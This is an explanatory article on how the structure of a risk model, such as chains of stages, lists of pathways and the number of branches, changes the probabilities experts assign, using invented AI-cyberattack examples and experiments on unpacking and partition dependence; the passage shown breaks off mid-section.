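# How the structure of a risk model changes the probabilities people give it: partition dependence, unpacking and anchoring

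## Risk models and the probabilities put into them

A risk model sets out, part by part, how a harm could come about and gives each part a probability. Engineers built early ones for missiles, spacecraft and nuclear reactors, and researchers now build them for harms from artificial intelligence (AI). Analysts can take the probabilities from records of past failures where these exist. If the harm is rare or has never happened, they ask experts instead, usually through a structured procedure called elicitation. The experts' answers depend on what they know about the harm, but also on how many parts the model has, which causes it names and which it leaves under "other", and what numbers the experts have already seen.

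### One event described in three ways

An analyst might want to estimate the probability that a cyberattack made possible by AI does major damage within the next twelve months. "Major" needs a definition, and the analyst can borrow the thresholds in a California law, Senate Bill 53. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the law counts a risk as catastrophic if it could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage.

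The simplest method is to ask people how probable the whole event is, in this case such an attack within the year. Their answer is a direct estimate.

The analyst can also build a conjunctive model, a chain of stages that must all happen for the outcome to occur, and have the expert judge the probability of each stage assuming the earlier ones have happened. In stage A, some group launches an attack on a major target that it could not have mounted without AI. In stage B, at least one such attack gets past the target's defences. In stage C, at least one attack that got through does damage above the threshold.

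In a disjunctive model, the analyst instead lists pathways, any one of which is enough to produce the outcome. One is ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Another is sabotage of infrastructure such as a power grid. A third entry, "any other route", covers everything else, from a poisoned software update to methods nobody has thought of.

Published risk models use these forms and mixtures of them. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of AI-assisted cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's model of AI catastrophe multiplies the probabilities of six premises.

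### Event trees and fault trees

Safety engineers draw a chain of stages as an event tree, which starts from an initiating event and runs forward in time, forking at each point where something can go one way or the other. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) sketches one for AI. It starts when a developer releases a model that can create highly convincing phishing schemes, without sufficient safeguards. The first fork is whether attackers adapt it. If they do, the next is whether existing defences detect the new method. If the defences miss it, the last is whether the attack compromises critical infrastructure. The outcomes range from minor disruption to a widespread failure of the power grid.

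A fault tree starts with the unwanted outcome, called the "top event", and works back to its causes through logical gates. An OR gate requires only one of the causes beneath it to occur, while an AND gate requires all of them. In the cyberattack example, the three pathways would sit under an OR gate. Beneath ransomware there might be an AND gate joining a gang with a capable AI model, malware that escapes detection, and victims without usable backups. Analysts often combine the two kinds of tree, using an event tree for the sequence of events and fault trees for the safety systems that might fail along the way.

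Jackson and colleagues trace the first large-scale use of both methods to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. In *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) report that NASA avoided quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident of 1986 because a calculation early in the Apollo project had given an unacceptably low probability of mission success. They also warn that a fault tree covers only the faults that the analyst considers realistic, not every possible cause of failure.

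### Multiplying stages

The conditional probability P(B given A) is the probability of B in the cases where A happens. The chain rule uses conditional probabilities to build up the probability that several things all happen:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Suppose an expert gives stage A a probability of 0.4, stage B 0.25 given A, and stage C 0.2 given A and B. (All the figures for the cyberattack are invented.) The product is 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.02, or 2 percent. The same answers fix the probability of every other way the year could end:

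| How the year ends | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No group launches such an attack | 1 − 0.4 | 0.60 |
| Groups attack, and defences stop every attempt | 0.4 × 0.75 | 0.30 |
| An attack gets through, with damage below the threshold | 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.8 | 0.08 |
| An attack gets through, with damage above the threshold | 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.2 | 0.02 |

Each row is a branch. No two branches can both be true, and the four together cover everything that could happen, so they form a partition and their probabilities add up to 1.

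Multiplying the answers gives the right result only if the expert treats the later probabilities as conditional, as the word "given" requires. In this example B cannot happen without A, so the unconditional probability of B is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10. The unconditional probability of C, which needs both, is 0.02. An expert who misreads the questions and gives unconditional probabilities throughout will answer 0.4, 0.10 and 0.02. Their product is 0.0008, one twenty-fifth of the correct value, because it includes the 0.4 for stage A three times and the 0.25 for stage B twice.

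An analyst can ignore the conditions only if the stages are independent, meaning that learning the outcome of one stage doesn't change the probabilities of the others. That is a strong assumption for AI. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model useful for creating malware is probably also useful for evading detection, yet they note that most current risk models treat their parameters as independent. Modelling the connections is laborious because five parameters make ten pairs, and ten parameters make forty-five.

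### Adding pathways

For a list of pathways the analyst needs the probability that at least one of them occurs. With two pathways, ransomware (R) and sabotage (S), the rule is:

P(R or S) = P(R) + P(S) − P(R and S)

Without the subtraction, a year in which both ransomware and sabotage cross the threshold would be counted twice, once in P(R) and once in P(S). With a third pathway, any other route (O), the analyst adds the three probabilities, subtracts the overlap of each pair, and adds back the overlap of all three, because subtracting the pairs removes it from the total entirely.

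Suppose the expert gives ransomware a probability of 0.010, sabotage 0.008 and any other route 0.004, which sum to 0.022. If ransomware and sabotage overlap with probability 0.001, sabotage and the other routes overlap with probability 0.001, and the remaining overlaps are zero, the probability of at least one of the three is 0.022 − 0.002 = 0.020.

When the pathways are independent, the probability that none of them occurs is the product of their separate probabilities of not occurring, so the probability of at least one is 1 − (0.990 × 0.992 × 0.996), or about 0.0218. Many analysts ignore the overlaps and add the probabilities, which Stamatelatos and colleagues call the rare-event approximation. They write that it overestimates the result by up to about ten percent when each probability is below 0.1. That is fair for two or three independent pathways, but the error grows as more are added.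 Ten independent pathways at 0.09 each add up to 0.90, while the exact figure is 0.61.

An analyst can avoid overlaps by asking which pathway will cross the threshold first. Barring ties, only one pathway can be first, so the pathways become branches and their probabilities add exactly.

### The consistency requirement

The chain and the list both came to 0.02, as they must if they describe the same event. Probabilities apply to events in the world, so two descriptions that cover exactly the same possibilities must get the same probability, however different they look.

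This follows from a broader standard that philosophers call coherence, which Joyce (2009) states as three conditions on a person's degrees of belief. First, belief in a logical truth is higher than belief in a contradiction. Second, belief in any other statement lies between those two or equals one of them. Third, belief in "X or Y" plus belief in "X and Y" equals belief in X plus belief in Y. The third condition is the union rule with its terms rearranged.

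A traditional argument for coherence uses bets. If a ticket pays $100 when the cyberattack happens, an expert whose stage answers multiply to 0.05 should regard $5 as a fair price for it. If the same expert directly estimates the probability at 0.02, $2 is also a fair price. Someone can then sell the expert the ticket for $5 and buy it back for $2, leaving the expert $3 poorer whether or not an attack happens. *Measures of incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2002) quantifies how incoherent a set of prices is by the rate at which an opponent can force a sure loss, after adjusting for the size of the bets.

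People do not automatically meet the standard. *Support Theory* (1994) presents a psychological theory based on the premise that different descriptions of one event can lead people to judge its probability differently.

The requirement applies only if the descriptions are equivalent, and in a risk model this needs checking. Stage A, as worded, requires a group to launch the attack. If an AI system could also do such damage with no group behind it, the chain covers less than the direct question, and a lower product is then correct. The same is true of a list with no entry for other routes. In such cases, coherence requires only that the narrower description not get a higher probability than the wider one. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a drawback of splitting a scenario finely. Smaller parts are easier to judge, but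 the explicit list will miss some real possibilities that an expert judging the whole might have allowed for.

### When data cannot correct the judgment

An inconsistency of this kind does limited harm when there are many recorded outcomes. Insurers, for example, can check a model of flood risk against flood records and correct a bad starting figure.

The cyberattack estimates cannot be corrected in this way. Suppose the direct estimate is 2 percent a year, the chain gives 5 percent, and a year passes without an attack. The probability of a quiet year is 0.98 under the lower estimate and 0.95 under the higher one, so the quiet year favours the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.03. Ten quiet years favour it by a factor of about 1.4. Reaching odds of twenty to one on this evidence alone would take about 97 quiet years, and attackers, defenders and AI systems would all have to stay as they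 are throughout.

An attack would not prove a 2 percent estimate wrong either, because events with that probability happen one time in fifty. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) makes a related distinction between "good" decisions, which turn out well, and "correct" decisions, which were supported by the information available at the time. It is written for people who want to make correct decisions.

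A regulator with a risk limit of 3 percent would approve the system based on the direct estimate but reject it based on the product of the stage estimates, even though only the form of the question changed.

AI risk models are exposed to this problem because so many of their inputs are judgments. Touzet and colleagues explain that historical data is lacking and that testing under near-real-world conditions is intractable, which leaves expert elicitation as a main way to fill the gap. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends using expert opinion when historical data is scarce. Expert opinion is still needed when AI systems have been tested. As Jackson and colleagues observe, most evaluations measure performance under controlled and simplified conditions, but a risk model has to estimate what happens when adaptive attackers go after real targets.

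In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 experts put the probability of catastrophic harm within five years at 10 percent or more in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk, if current trends continue. The study defined catastrophic harm as harm on the scale of a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Under the union rule, the probability of at least one catastrophe depends on how the catastrophes are related. With a probability of exactly 10 percent in each of the 18 areas, it would be 10 percent if the catastrophes always occurred together and 85 percent if they were independent.

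### Incoherence and inaccuracy

The usual way to show that judgments about an event that has not occurred are biased is to ask about it in two equivalent ways and compare the answers. If an expert gives an attack a 2 percent probability when asked directly, but gives probabilities for its stages that multiply to 5 percent, at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

The comparison does not show which estimate is wrong. The direct estimate may be right, the product may be right, or both may be wrong, with the true figure at 10 percent. Averaging the answers to 3.5 percent would remove the conflict but might take the expert further from the truth. Judgments are incoherent when they conflict with each other and inaccurate when they differ from the truth. An expert who answers 30 percent to the direct question, and whose stage answers also multiply to 30 percent, is coherent but may be badly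 wrong.

A researcher can also randomly assign people to two groups and give each group a different version of the question. No one then gives contradictory answers, but the groups should know about the same amount on average. If their average answers differ by more than chance would explain, that is good evidence that the form of the question affects people's judgments, though it does not show which form makes them more accurate.

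Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, apply the same logic to panels of language models that stand in for human experts. Since the quantities they want cannot be observed, they set tests that any reliable estimator must pass, though passing does not prove its estimates right. One test uses substitutes, which are similar questions with known answers. Researchers need the same sort of outside evidence to tell whether the direct question or the chain gives more accurate probabilities, and they must then argue that the substitutes are similar enough to an event that has never happened.

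## Unpacking: how listing the parts of an event changes its judged probability

Psychologists use the term "unpacking" for rewording the description of an event to list some of its parts, such as changing "a major cyberattack" to "a ransomware attack, sabotage of infrastructure or any other major cyberattack". Both versions describe the same event, so coherence requires that they get the same probability, but people often give the longer one a higher probability, and sometimes a lower one. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler developed *Support Theory* to explain why unpacking changes people's answers, and later researchers have mostly built on the theory or tried to correct it.

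### How support theory works

In support theory, people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Each description A has a support, s(A), which is the strength of the evidence a person sees for it. That evidence may be a statistic, such as a homicide rate, or an impression, such as how much a student resembles the stereotype of an engineer.

If exactly one of two descriptions, A and B, is true, the judged probability of A is its share of their combined support:

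Judged P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

The theory also makes an assumption about general and detailed descriptions. Suppose A is a general description, and A1 and A2 are parts that do not overlap and together cover everything in A. Then:

s(A) ≤ s(A1 or A2) ≤ s(A1) + s(A2)

A list of an event's parts has at least as much support as a general description of the event. When people consider each part separately, the parts' total support is at least as great as the list's. *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment* (Koehler, Brenner and Tversky, 1997) explains that a list may remind people of possibilities they would have overlooked, or draw more attention to those they already had in mind. Even with a list, people seem to form one overall impression instead of assessing every item and adding up the results.

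Suppose an AI-assisted cyberattack has just done major damage, and investigators know that the attackers used exactly one of four methods: ransomware, sabotage, a poisoned software update or bank theft. For one expert, these methods have supports of 4, 3, 2 and 1 when considered separately. If that support counted in full, the expert's probabilities would be 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent.

The analyst asks only how probable ransomware is. The expert weighs it against "some other method", which covers three methods with a total support of 6. Because the description is vague, the expert counts only half of that support, or 3. The judged probability of ransomware is 4/(4 + 3), or 57.1 percent. If the analyst asks about "some other method" instead, the answer is 3/(3 + 4), or 42.9 percent. The two answers add up to 100 percent because each divides one of the two supports by their sum.

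The analyst then asks about the other three methods in turn, and each time the expert halves the support for whatever falls under "some other method":

| Method in the question | Its support | Support for "some other method" | Judged probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | 4 | half of 6 = 3 | 57.1% |
| Sabotage | 3 | half of 7 = 3.5 | 46.2% |
| Poisoned update | 2 | half of 8 = 4 | 33.3% |
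| Bank theft | 1 | half of 9 = 4.5 | 18.2% |

The answers total 154.8 percent, and they would exceed 100 percent with any other degree of discounting. In every question, the expert divides a method's support by less than the full support for all four methods, which is 10. Each answer is therefore larger than that method's share of the 10, and those shares add up to 100 percent.

The expert gave "some other method" 42.9 percent. If the question had read "sabotage, a poisoned update or bank theft", and the list had a support of 4.5, the answer would have been 4.5/(4.5 + 4), or 52.9 percent. The separate answers for those three methods total 97.7 percent. Researchers call both increases over the general question subadditivity, but here the first is 10 percentage points and the second is 54.8, so it matters whether a risk model uses a single question with a list or the sum of separate answers.

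A simple bias toward whichever possibility the question names would also push the total above 100 percent. Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, reject that explanation because such a bias would also inflate the total when people judge between two specific possibilities, and those judgments typically add up to 100 percent.

### Experiments in which unpacking raised probabilities

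In Tversky and Koehler's best-known example, the probabilities people gave to death from heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to more than the probability they gave to death from natural causes as a whole. *Support Theory* also reports that subadditivity was weaker when people judged frequencies instead of probabilities, and that unpacking the alternative to an event lowered the event's judged probability.

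In 1997 Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky tested the effect of listing an event's parts within a single question. They described a criminal trial to two groups. One group judged the probability that the trial would not result in a guilty verdict. The other judged the probability of either a not guilty verdict or a hung jury (a jury that cannot agree). The second group's median answer was higher. People also judged death from homicide "by an acquaintance or by a stranger" more probable than death from homicide, with accidental death as the alternative in both cases.

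*Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings* (Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski, 2001) points out that Rottenstreich and Tversky predicted that unpacking would raise the judged probability in three problems, but found that it did in only two. In both of those, the list may have raised the probability by reminding people of possibilities they had overlooked. People who read "not guilty" may not think of a hung jury, and the words "acquaintance" and "stranger" may bring to mind crimes of passion or other killings that "homicide" alone does not. If so, a list should have less effect on an expert who has already thought of everything in it.

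Koehler and colleagues had people judge every branch of a partition separately. They told 115 Stanford students and staff about college students who each majored in economics, political science, psychology or sociology. For each student, participants learned of one course the student had taken and judged the probability of one major. Everyone judged all sixteen combinations of four courses and four majors. The researchers mixed the order and changed the students' names so that participants wouldn't feel pressed to make their answers add up. They also told participants that giving one major 35 percent meant giving the other three a combined 65 percent. Even so, only 7 of the 115 people had totals of 100 percent or less.

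The totals also depended on the course. Another 46 students had rated how closely each course was related to each major. Statistics and Western Civilization scored well above French Literature and Modern Physics for all four majors. Statistics and Western Civilization also produced higher total probabilities, although a course that fits all four majors equally well is no help in choosing between them. Koehler and colleagues call this the enhancement effect. They explain it by supposing that people pay less attention to the alternatives when the possibility in question looks strong. In their formula, the expert counts only a fraction w of the alternatives' support:

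w = 1 − b × s(A)

Here b is a positive constant, and s(A) is the support for the possibility being judged. With b at 0.1, the four answers in the cyberattack example total 125 percent. If new evidence then doubles the support for every method, the total rises to 170 percent. If w were instead fixed at one half, the total would be 155 percent both before and after the new evidence, because doubling every support cancels out of the formula. People judging a murder case with five suspects also gave higher totals when they had read more incriminating information about all of them. A briefing that made every pathway to an AI catastrophe look more plausible could raise a panel's total in the same way, even if it gave no reason to think that a catastrophe by one pathway made a catastrophe by another more likely.

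Brenner and Koehler looked more closely at how people discount alternatives. In their example, a popular incumbent faces several challengers in an election. Someone judging the incumbent's chances may think only of reasons the incumbent could lose, such as a scandal, without considering each challenger's strengths. Someone judging a weak challenger's chances is more likely to think of the stronger candidates one by one. In their four experiments, the discount on an alternative appeared to depend on both the alternative itself and the group it belonged to. The single factor of one half in the worked example is therefore a simplification.

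### Search planners and other experts

Hill (2012), in *Cognition in the woods*, interviewed 32 men who had planned searches for people lost in the wilderness, work that involves judging probabilities. They had planned about 26 searches on average, though some had planned only one. Each man saw a map with a marked search area of 29 square kilometres, heard about a missing deer hunter, and judged the probability that the hunter was inside the area and the probability that the hunter had left it. Half the men then judged the probability that the hunter was in each of five segments of the area, one at a time. The other half judged the probability that he had left by each of five possible exits. Finally, everyone repeated the two original judgments.

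The men who considered the exits raised their average probability that the hunter had left from 0.19 to 0.22, while those who considered the segments lowered theirs from 0.16 to 0.14. The difference between the groups was statistically significant, but only 11 of the 32 men became more confident in the possibility they had unpacked.

When the men judged each part separately, the totals were much further from their original estimates. The probabilities for the five exits totalled 0.72 on average, nearly four times the 0.19 that the same men had first given to all ways out. The probabilities for the five segments totalled 1.07, up from an original 0.82, although the total for places that do not overlap cannot exceed 1. Of the 32 men, 25 gave the parts a higher total than they had given the whole. Asking these planners to consider the exits and then judge the whole again would have raised the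 estimate by three percentage points, while adding up their answers for the exits would have raised it by more than fifty.

Unpacking affected experienced planners too. Of the 16 with the most experience, 8 raised their judgment of the whole after unpacking it, compared with 3 of the 16 with the least, though the difference could be chance. The hunter was fictional, so the experiment can't show whether the higher or the lower estimates were better.

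In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the political psychologist Philip Tetlock reports a similar effect in scenario exercises. Political experts gave possible futures higher probabilities when the exercises unpacked those futures into more specific scenarios. Koehler and colleagues cite work on options traders that found totals that were too high, and Hill mentions physicians whose probabilities for a heart patient's possible outcomes totalled 164 percent on average.

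### When a list lowers the probability

Under support theory, listing examples of an event can raise its judged probability or leave it unchanged, but cannot lower it, because another item can only add support. *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2004) reports cases where a list did lower it. One question was about a businessman who does business with "a European country", or with "England, France, or some other European country". Listing typical examples made no difference to people's answers, but listing atypical ones lowered them. People gave death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" a lower probability than death from "a disease", although the two descriptions cover the same deaths. Researchers call this superadditivity, extending the term to single questions that list the parts, as they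 do with subadditivity.

Hadjichristidis and colleagues had seen the same pattern in their experiment of 2001, with 162 first-year students in Britain and the United States. In one of its problems, Sarah is a happy eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Some students judged how likely she is to hate some types of pets. Others judged how likely she is to hate "tarantulas or some other types of pets", which names a typical pet for a child to hate, or "horses or some other types of pets", which names an unusual one. Two further groups answered the general question after spending a minute memorising words that included either "tarantulas" or "horses". The average answers across all the problems were:

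| What the students saw | Average judged probability |
|---|---|
| General question | 56.2 |
| Question naming a typical example | 57.3 |
| Question naming an atypical example | 44.6 |
| General question after memorising a typical example | 55.1 |
| General question after memorising an atypical example | 55.0 |

Only the atypical example in the question itself made a clear difference, and it lowered the judged probability by nearly 12 points. The drop was significant both across students and across problems, though the analysis included only seven problems.

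Every version stated the alternative, in this case "as opposed to loving all pets", so that the students would not think the question about horses concerned some special category of pets. Hadjichristidis and colleagues accept that an unusual example broadens the category people have in mind, but they argue that this is how the effect works rather than a misunderstanding of the task.

Superadditivity can occur even without a list. In 1999 Laura Macchi, Daniel Osherson and David Krantz found that when there were only two possibilities and both had little support, people's separate probabilities for them added up to less than 1. This is harder for support theory to explain than a drop caused by listing odd examples, because the theory's basic formula makes the probabilities of two such possibilities add up to exactly 1.

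*Unpacking Unpacking* (Redden and Frederick, 2011) reports six studies in which unpacking an event often made it seem less likely, especially when people already had the details readily in mind. The evidence suggests that people find a longer description harder to process and take that difficulty as a sign that the event is unlikely. This could matter for specialists, who gain little from reminders but still have to read the longer question.

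### Similar and varied examples

The combination of examples in a list also affects the judged probability. In *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai asked some Italians for the probability that a businessman would travel to "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city", and asked others about "Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki or some other European city". In earlier tests, the researchers had matched the cities for how typical they were and how likely he was to visit them, so the main difference was that the second list covered more of Europe.

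In the larger of the first two experiments, 131 people judged twelve events of this kind. Those who read varied lists gave probabilities about 5 percentage points higher on average than those who read lists of similar examples. In the smaller experiment, a third group read no examples, and their average fell between those of the other two groups.

The effect of variety was not explained by people understanding the categories more narrowly. People might have taken the Eastern European cities as a hint that the question was only about Eastern Europe, so the researchers asked 102 other people whether various cases counted as examples of each category. For three of the twelve events, all involving vague categories such as a present for one's mother, people who had read the similar examples did understand the category more narrowly. But the effect of variety was about as strong for the other nine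 events.

A lottery experiment was even harder to misunderstand. Someone holds tickets 51 to 100 in a 100-ticket lottery, so their chance of winning is exactly one half. One group judged how probable it was that this person would win with ticket 70, 72, 74 or any other ticket they held. The other group judged the same event with 57, 74 and 89 as the listed tickets. On a scale from 1 to 6, the average rating was 3.68 when the listed numbers were close together and 3.98 when they were spread out.

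The phrase "AI catastrophe" is at least as vague as "a present for one's mother". A panel that reads a list of cyberattacks followed by "or any other AI catastrophe" may reasonably think the analyst means cyberattacks and similar events. If that panel gives a lower estimate than a panel with a more varied list, part of the gap may arise because the two panels understood the question differently, not because of a bias in judging probabilities.

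### What the rival explanations predict for AI scenarios

Suppose three groups of experts judge the probability that AI causes a catastrophe within twenty years. The first group reads only that question. The second group's question adds "through an engineered pandemic, an attack on the power grid, loss of control over an AI system, or any other route". The third group's question instead adds "through self-copying nanomachines, an AI-founded religion that takes over several governments, hypnotic broadcasts, or any other route". All three questions cover the same possibilities. None of the experiments above asked about AI, so predictions about how these groups would answer are extrapolations.

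**Memory and salience.** Under support theory, both lists should produce answers at least as high as the general question. The far-fetched examples have little support, so listing them should add little, but it could not lower the answer. Two results from the experiment with Sarah's pets count against this explanation. Naming horses lowered the answers, and memorising the word "horses" beforehand had no effect, although it should have made the example easy to recall. The research on varied examples also tested memory, by asking 494 people to list as many members of a category as they could in 45 seconds. Those who had read varied examples drew on slightly more subcategories, 2.99 on average compared with 2.76, but this difference did not explain why they gave higher probabilities.

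Sloman and colleagues proposed that people read a general description narrowly, by thinking of its typical examples, and that listed examples can replace the ones that would otherwise have come to mind. Listing familiar AI scenarios would then make no difference, because the experts were already thinking of them. Listing unfamiliar scenarios would lower the answer if the evidence for them is weak, but should raise it if the evidence is strong. Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai report that the 2004 experiments confirmed this last prediction too.

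Whether adding a scenario to a list raises or lowers the judged probability may depend on whether people add or average the support for each scenario. If an expert thinks of three scenarios with supports of 6, 5 and 4, the total is 15 and the average is 5. Adding a far-fetched scenario with a support of 1 raises the total to 16 but lowers the average to 4. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski suggest that people add when they reason about frequencies and average when they reason about resemblance. They cite an experiment in which people read about Linda, an outspoken and socially conscious woman. "Linda is a journalist" had more support than "Linda is a journalist or a realtor", even though the second statement is true whenever the first is. AI catastrophes have no past frequency to count, so experts may well judge by how much a list resembles their idea of such a catastrophe, in which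 case far-fetched examples would lower their estimates.

**Mental sampling.** Other researchers think that people judge probabilities by imagining cases. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sundh and colleagues, 2023) proposes that the brain generates possible cases one after another, each tending to resemble the last, and judges probability by the proportion that fit the description. *The Bayesian Sampler* makes the general point that anything affecting how easily people can generate such cases will affect the probabilities they give.

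In models of this kind, people can start from the examples in a question when they imagine cases. If they start from a typical example, the next cases they imagine will probably fit the description too, which raises their judgment. If they start from an atypical one, they can easily drift to cases that don't fit, which lowers it. These models therefore predict a higher answer from the experts with the familiar list and a lower one from those with the far-fetched list. In *Where do hypotheses come from?*, Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman produced both effects in one experimental setup by changing how typical the examples were. The starting point should matter less as people imagine more cases, so giving experts more time ought to help. The evidence for this is weaker, because Dasgupta and colleagues only partly confirmed their predictions about time pressure and mental load.

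*Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (2009) uses the mathematics of quantum theory, in which routes to a conclusion can interfere with each other. The interference can be positive or negative, so the model can describe both increases and decreases in judged probability. This makes it less useful for predicting the effect of a new list of AI scenarios without other evidence about the direction of the interference.

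The **limited working memory** explanation mainly concerns experts who judge each scenario separately. To judge one scenario's probability, a person must compare it with alternatives, and can keep only a few of them in mind. Sprenger, Dougherty and colleagues (2011), in *Implications of Cognitive Load for Hypothesis Generation and Probability Judgment*, tested this idea with 167 people who learned what four regular customers ordered from a menu of eight dishes at an imaginary diner. Participants then judged the probability of every dish while remembering between one and eight letters.

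The eight probabilities for a menu should have totalled 100 percent, but their total averaged about 262 percent when people had one letter to remember and 272 percent when they had eight. Across two experiments, Sprenger and colleagues found that dividing people's attention during the judgment increased subadditivity. In the diner experiment, though, distraction explains only a small part of the excess.

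People tend to recall strong alternatives before weak ones. An expert judging how likely an engineered pandemic is would therefore probably compare it with other familiar dangers and forget far-fetched ones such as hypnotic broadcasts. The far-fetched scenarios would do little to lower the other probabilities, but each would add to the sum of the probabilities when the expert judged it separately.

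**Random noise.** *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) explains subadditivity by random errors in recall, without any special role for descriptions. In a simple version, a person estimates the probability of an event by recalling cases and counting those where it happened, but misreads each case with probability d. If the true proportion is p, the average estimate is:

p × (1 − 2d) + d

For two branches that cover every possibility, the errors cancel and the average total is 1. If an event has n non-overlapping parts, the estimates for the parts add up to (n − 1) × d more than the estimate for the whole, on average. This fits the two main findings about separate judgments, that pairs tend to add up to 1 and that the excess grows with the number of parts. The simple version does not explain why an atypical example lowers the answer to a single question, because it gives every description of the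 same event the same average estimate.

Noise disproportionately affects very improbable scenarios, because an error can hardly lower an estimate that is already near zero. With d at 0.01, a scenario whose true probability is zero gets an average estimate of 1 percent, so ten such scenarios add 10 percentage points to the total. If narrow reading or mental sampling also affects the experts, putting the same ten scenarios into a single question could lower their answer. The same list could therefore raise or lower the estimate, depending on whether the experts judged its items separately or together.

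## Partition dependence: the pull toward equal shares among branches

Analysts can rule out totals above 100 percent by showing an expert every branch at once and asking for probabilities that add up to 100. The number of branches still affects the answers, though, because people tend to give each branch a probability too close to an equal share, which is one half for two branches and one fifth for five. Psychologists call this partition dependence. An analyst can therefore raise the estimate for an outcome by splitting it into more branches, or lower it by splitting everything else, without giving the expert any new information.

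### Starting from equal shares

Someone who knows nothing about ten candidates for a prize may give each a one in ten chance of winning. Psychologists call this starting assumption an ignorance prior. With n branches, each branch gets a probability of 1/n, and an event that covers k of them gets k/n. This is a reasonable guess without any information, but it depends on what counts as a branch. If three of the candidates are women, the same person could divide the possible winners into "a woman" and "a man" and give a woman a probability of one half instead of three tenths.

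Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, suggest that people start from equal shares even when they do know something about the branches. They then adjust for what they know, but not far enough. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* expresses this kind of compromise as a linear combination of the support for an event and a prior belief. A simple version is:

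Judged P = w × (k/n) + (1 − w) × p

Here p is the probability the expert would give without the pull, and w, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the ignorance prior.

Suppose an expert's p for a major cyberattack this year is 10 percent, and w is 0.3. If the form has two branches, "major attack" and "no major attack", the expert answers 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 22 percent. The analyst might instead split "no major attack" into four branches: no attempts, failed attempts, minor damage and moderate damage. The major attack is then one branch of five, and the answer falls to 13 percent. If the analyst splits "major attack" into four branches by method and leaves "no major attack" whole, the attack covers four branches of five, and the expert's answers for those four add up to 31 percent.

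Another version of the formula uses odds, the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not:

ln(judged odds) = w × ln(k/(n − k)) + (1 − w) × ln(p/(1 − p))

With p at 10 percent and w at 0.3, the two formulas give:

| Branches that the attack covers | Equal share | Linear formula | Log-odds formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of two | 50% | 22% | 17.7% |
| One of five | 20% | 13% | 12.4% |
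| Four of five | 80% | 31% | 24.6% |

The formulas differ much more for rare events. On a form with two branches, the linear formula with w at 0.3 never gives less than 15 percent, even if the expert thinks the event is impossible. If p is 0.1 percent, the linear formula gives 15.1 percent and the log-odds formula gives 0.8 percent, which is still eight times what the expert believes. The weight w also means something different in each formula, so a modeller who estimates it with one cannot use that value in the other.

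*Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting* (2025) explains the pull differently. In this model, people have a definite belief about each branch but prefer to remain noncommittal, so they report probabilities that are close to their beliefs but spread more evenly. The model measures closeness by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and evenness by entropy. If c is the weight people put on evenness, the best compromise is to raise the probability they believe each branch has to the power 1/(1 + c) and then rescale the results to add up to 1.

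With c at 3/7, the power is 0.7. Raising beliefs of 10 and 90 percent to that power gives 0.200 and 0.929, which rescale to 17.7 and 82.3 percent. The log-odds formula gives the same result with w at 0.3. The two formulas always agree if the expert thinks the branches inside the event are equally likely, and the branches outside it are too. But the two accounts have different implications for an analyst, because an expert who adjusts too little may believe the distorted figure, while a noncommittal expert has a more definite belief that the analyst could try to recover.

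People may also lean toward equal shares at each stage of a chain, where they have to judge a conditional probability. Fox and Levav, in *Partition-Edit-Count*, propose that people do this by dividing up the possibilities, crossing out those that the condition rules out, and counting what remains. This can give the wrong answer, as in a well-known puzzle where a prize is behind one of three doors. A contestant picks a door, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens an empty one from the other two. Many people count two closed doors and give the contestant's door a chance of one half, but it is still one in three, because the host could have opened an empty door wherever the prize was. In the paper's experiments, irrelevant information, small changes in wording and the grouping of events all changed people's answers to conditional questions.

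### The hottest day of the week

A form with five branches shows people the partition directly. In *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Fox and Rottenstreich (2003) changed the partition just by rewording a question. Some people judged the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day the following week. This wording suggests two possibilities, that Sunday will be the hottest day or that it won't, so the ignorance prior is 1/2. Others judged the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven possibilities and an ignorance prior of 1/7.

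Their first study gave 94 people three questions of this kind, about the weather, a women's lacrosse league and the stock market. When the wording suggested the full list of possibilities, 49 percent of answers matched an equal share of that list, compared with 19 percent for the two-way wording.

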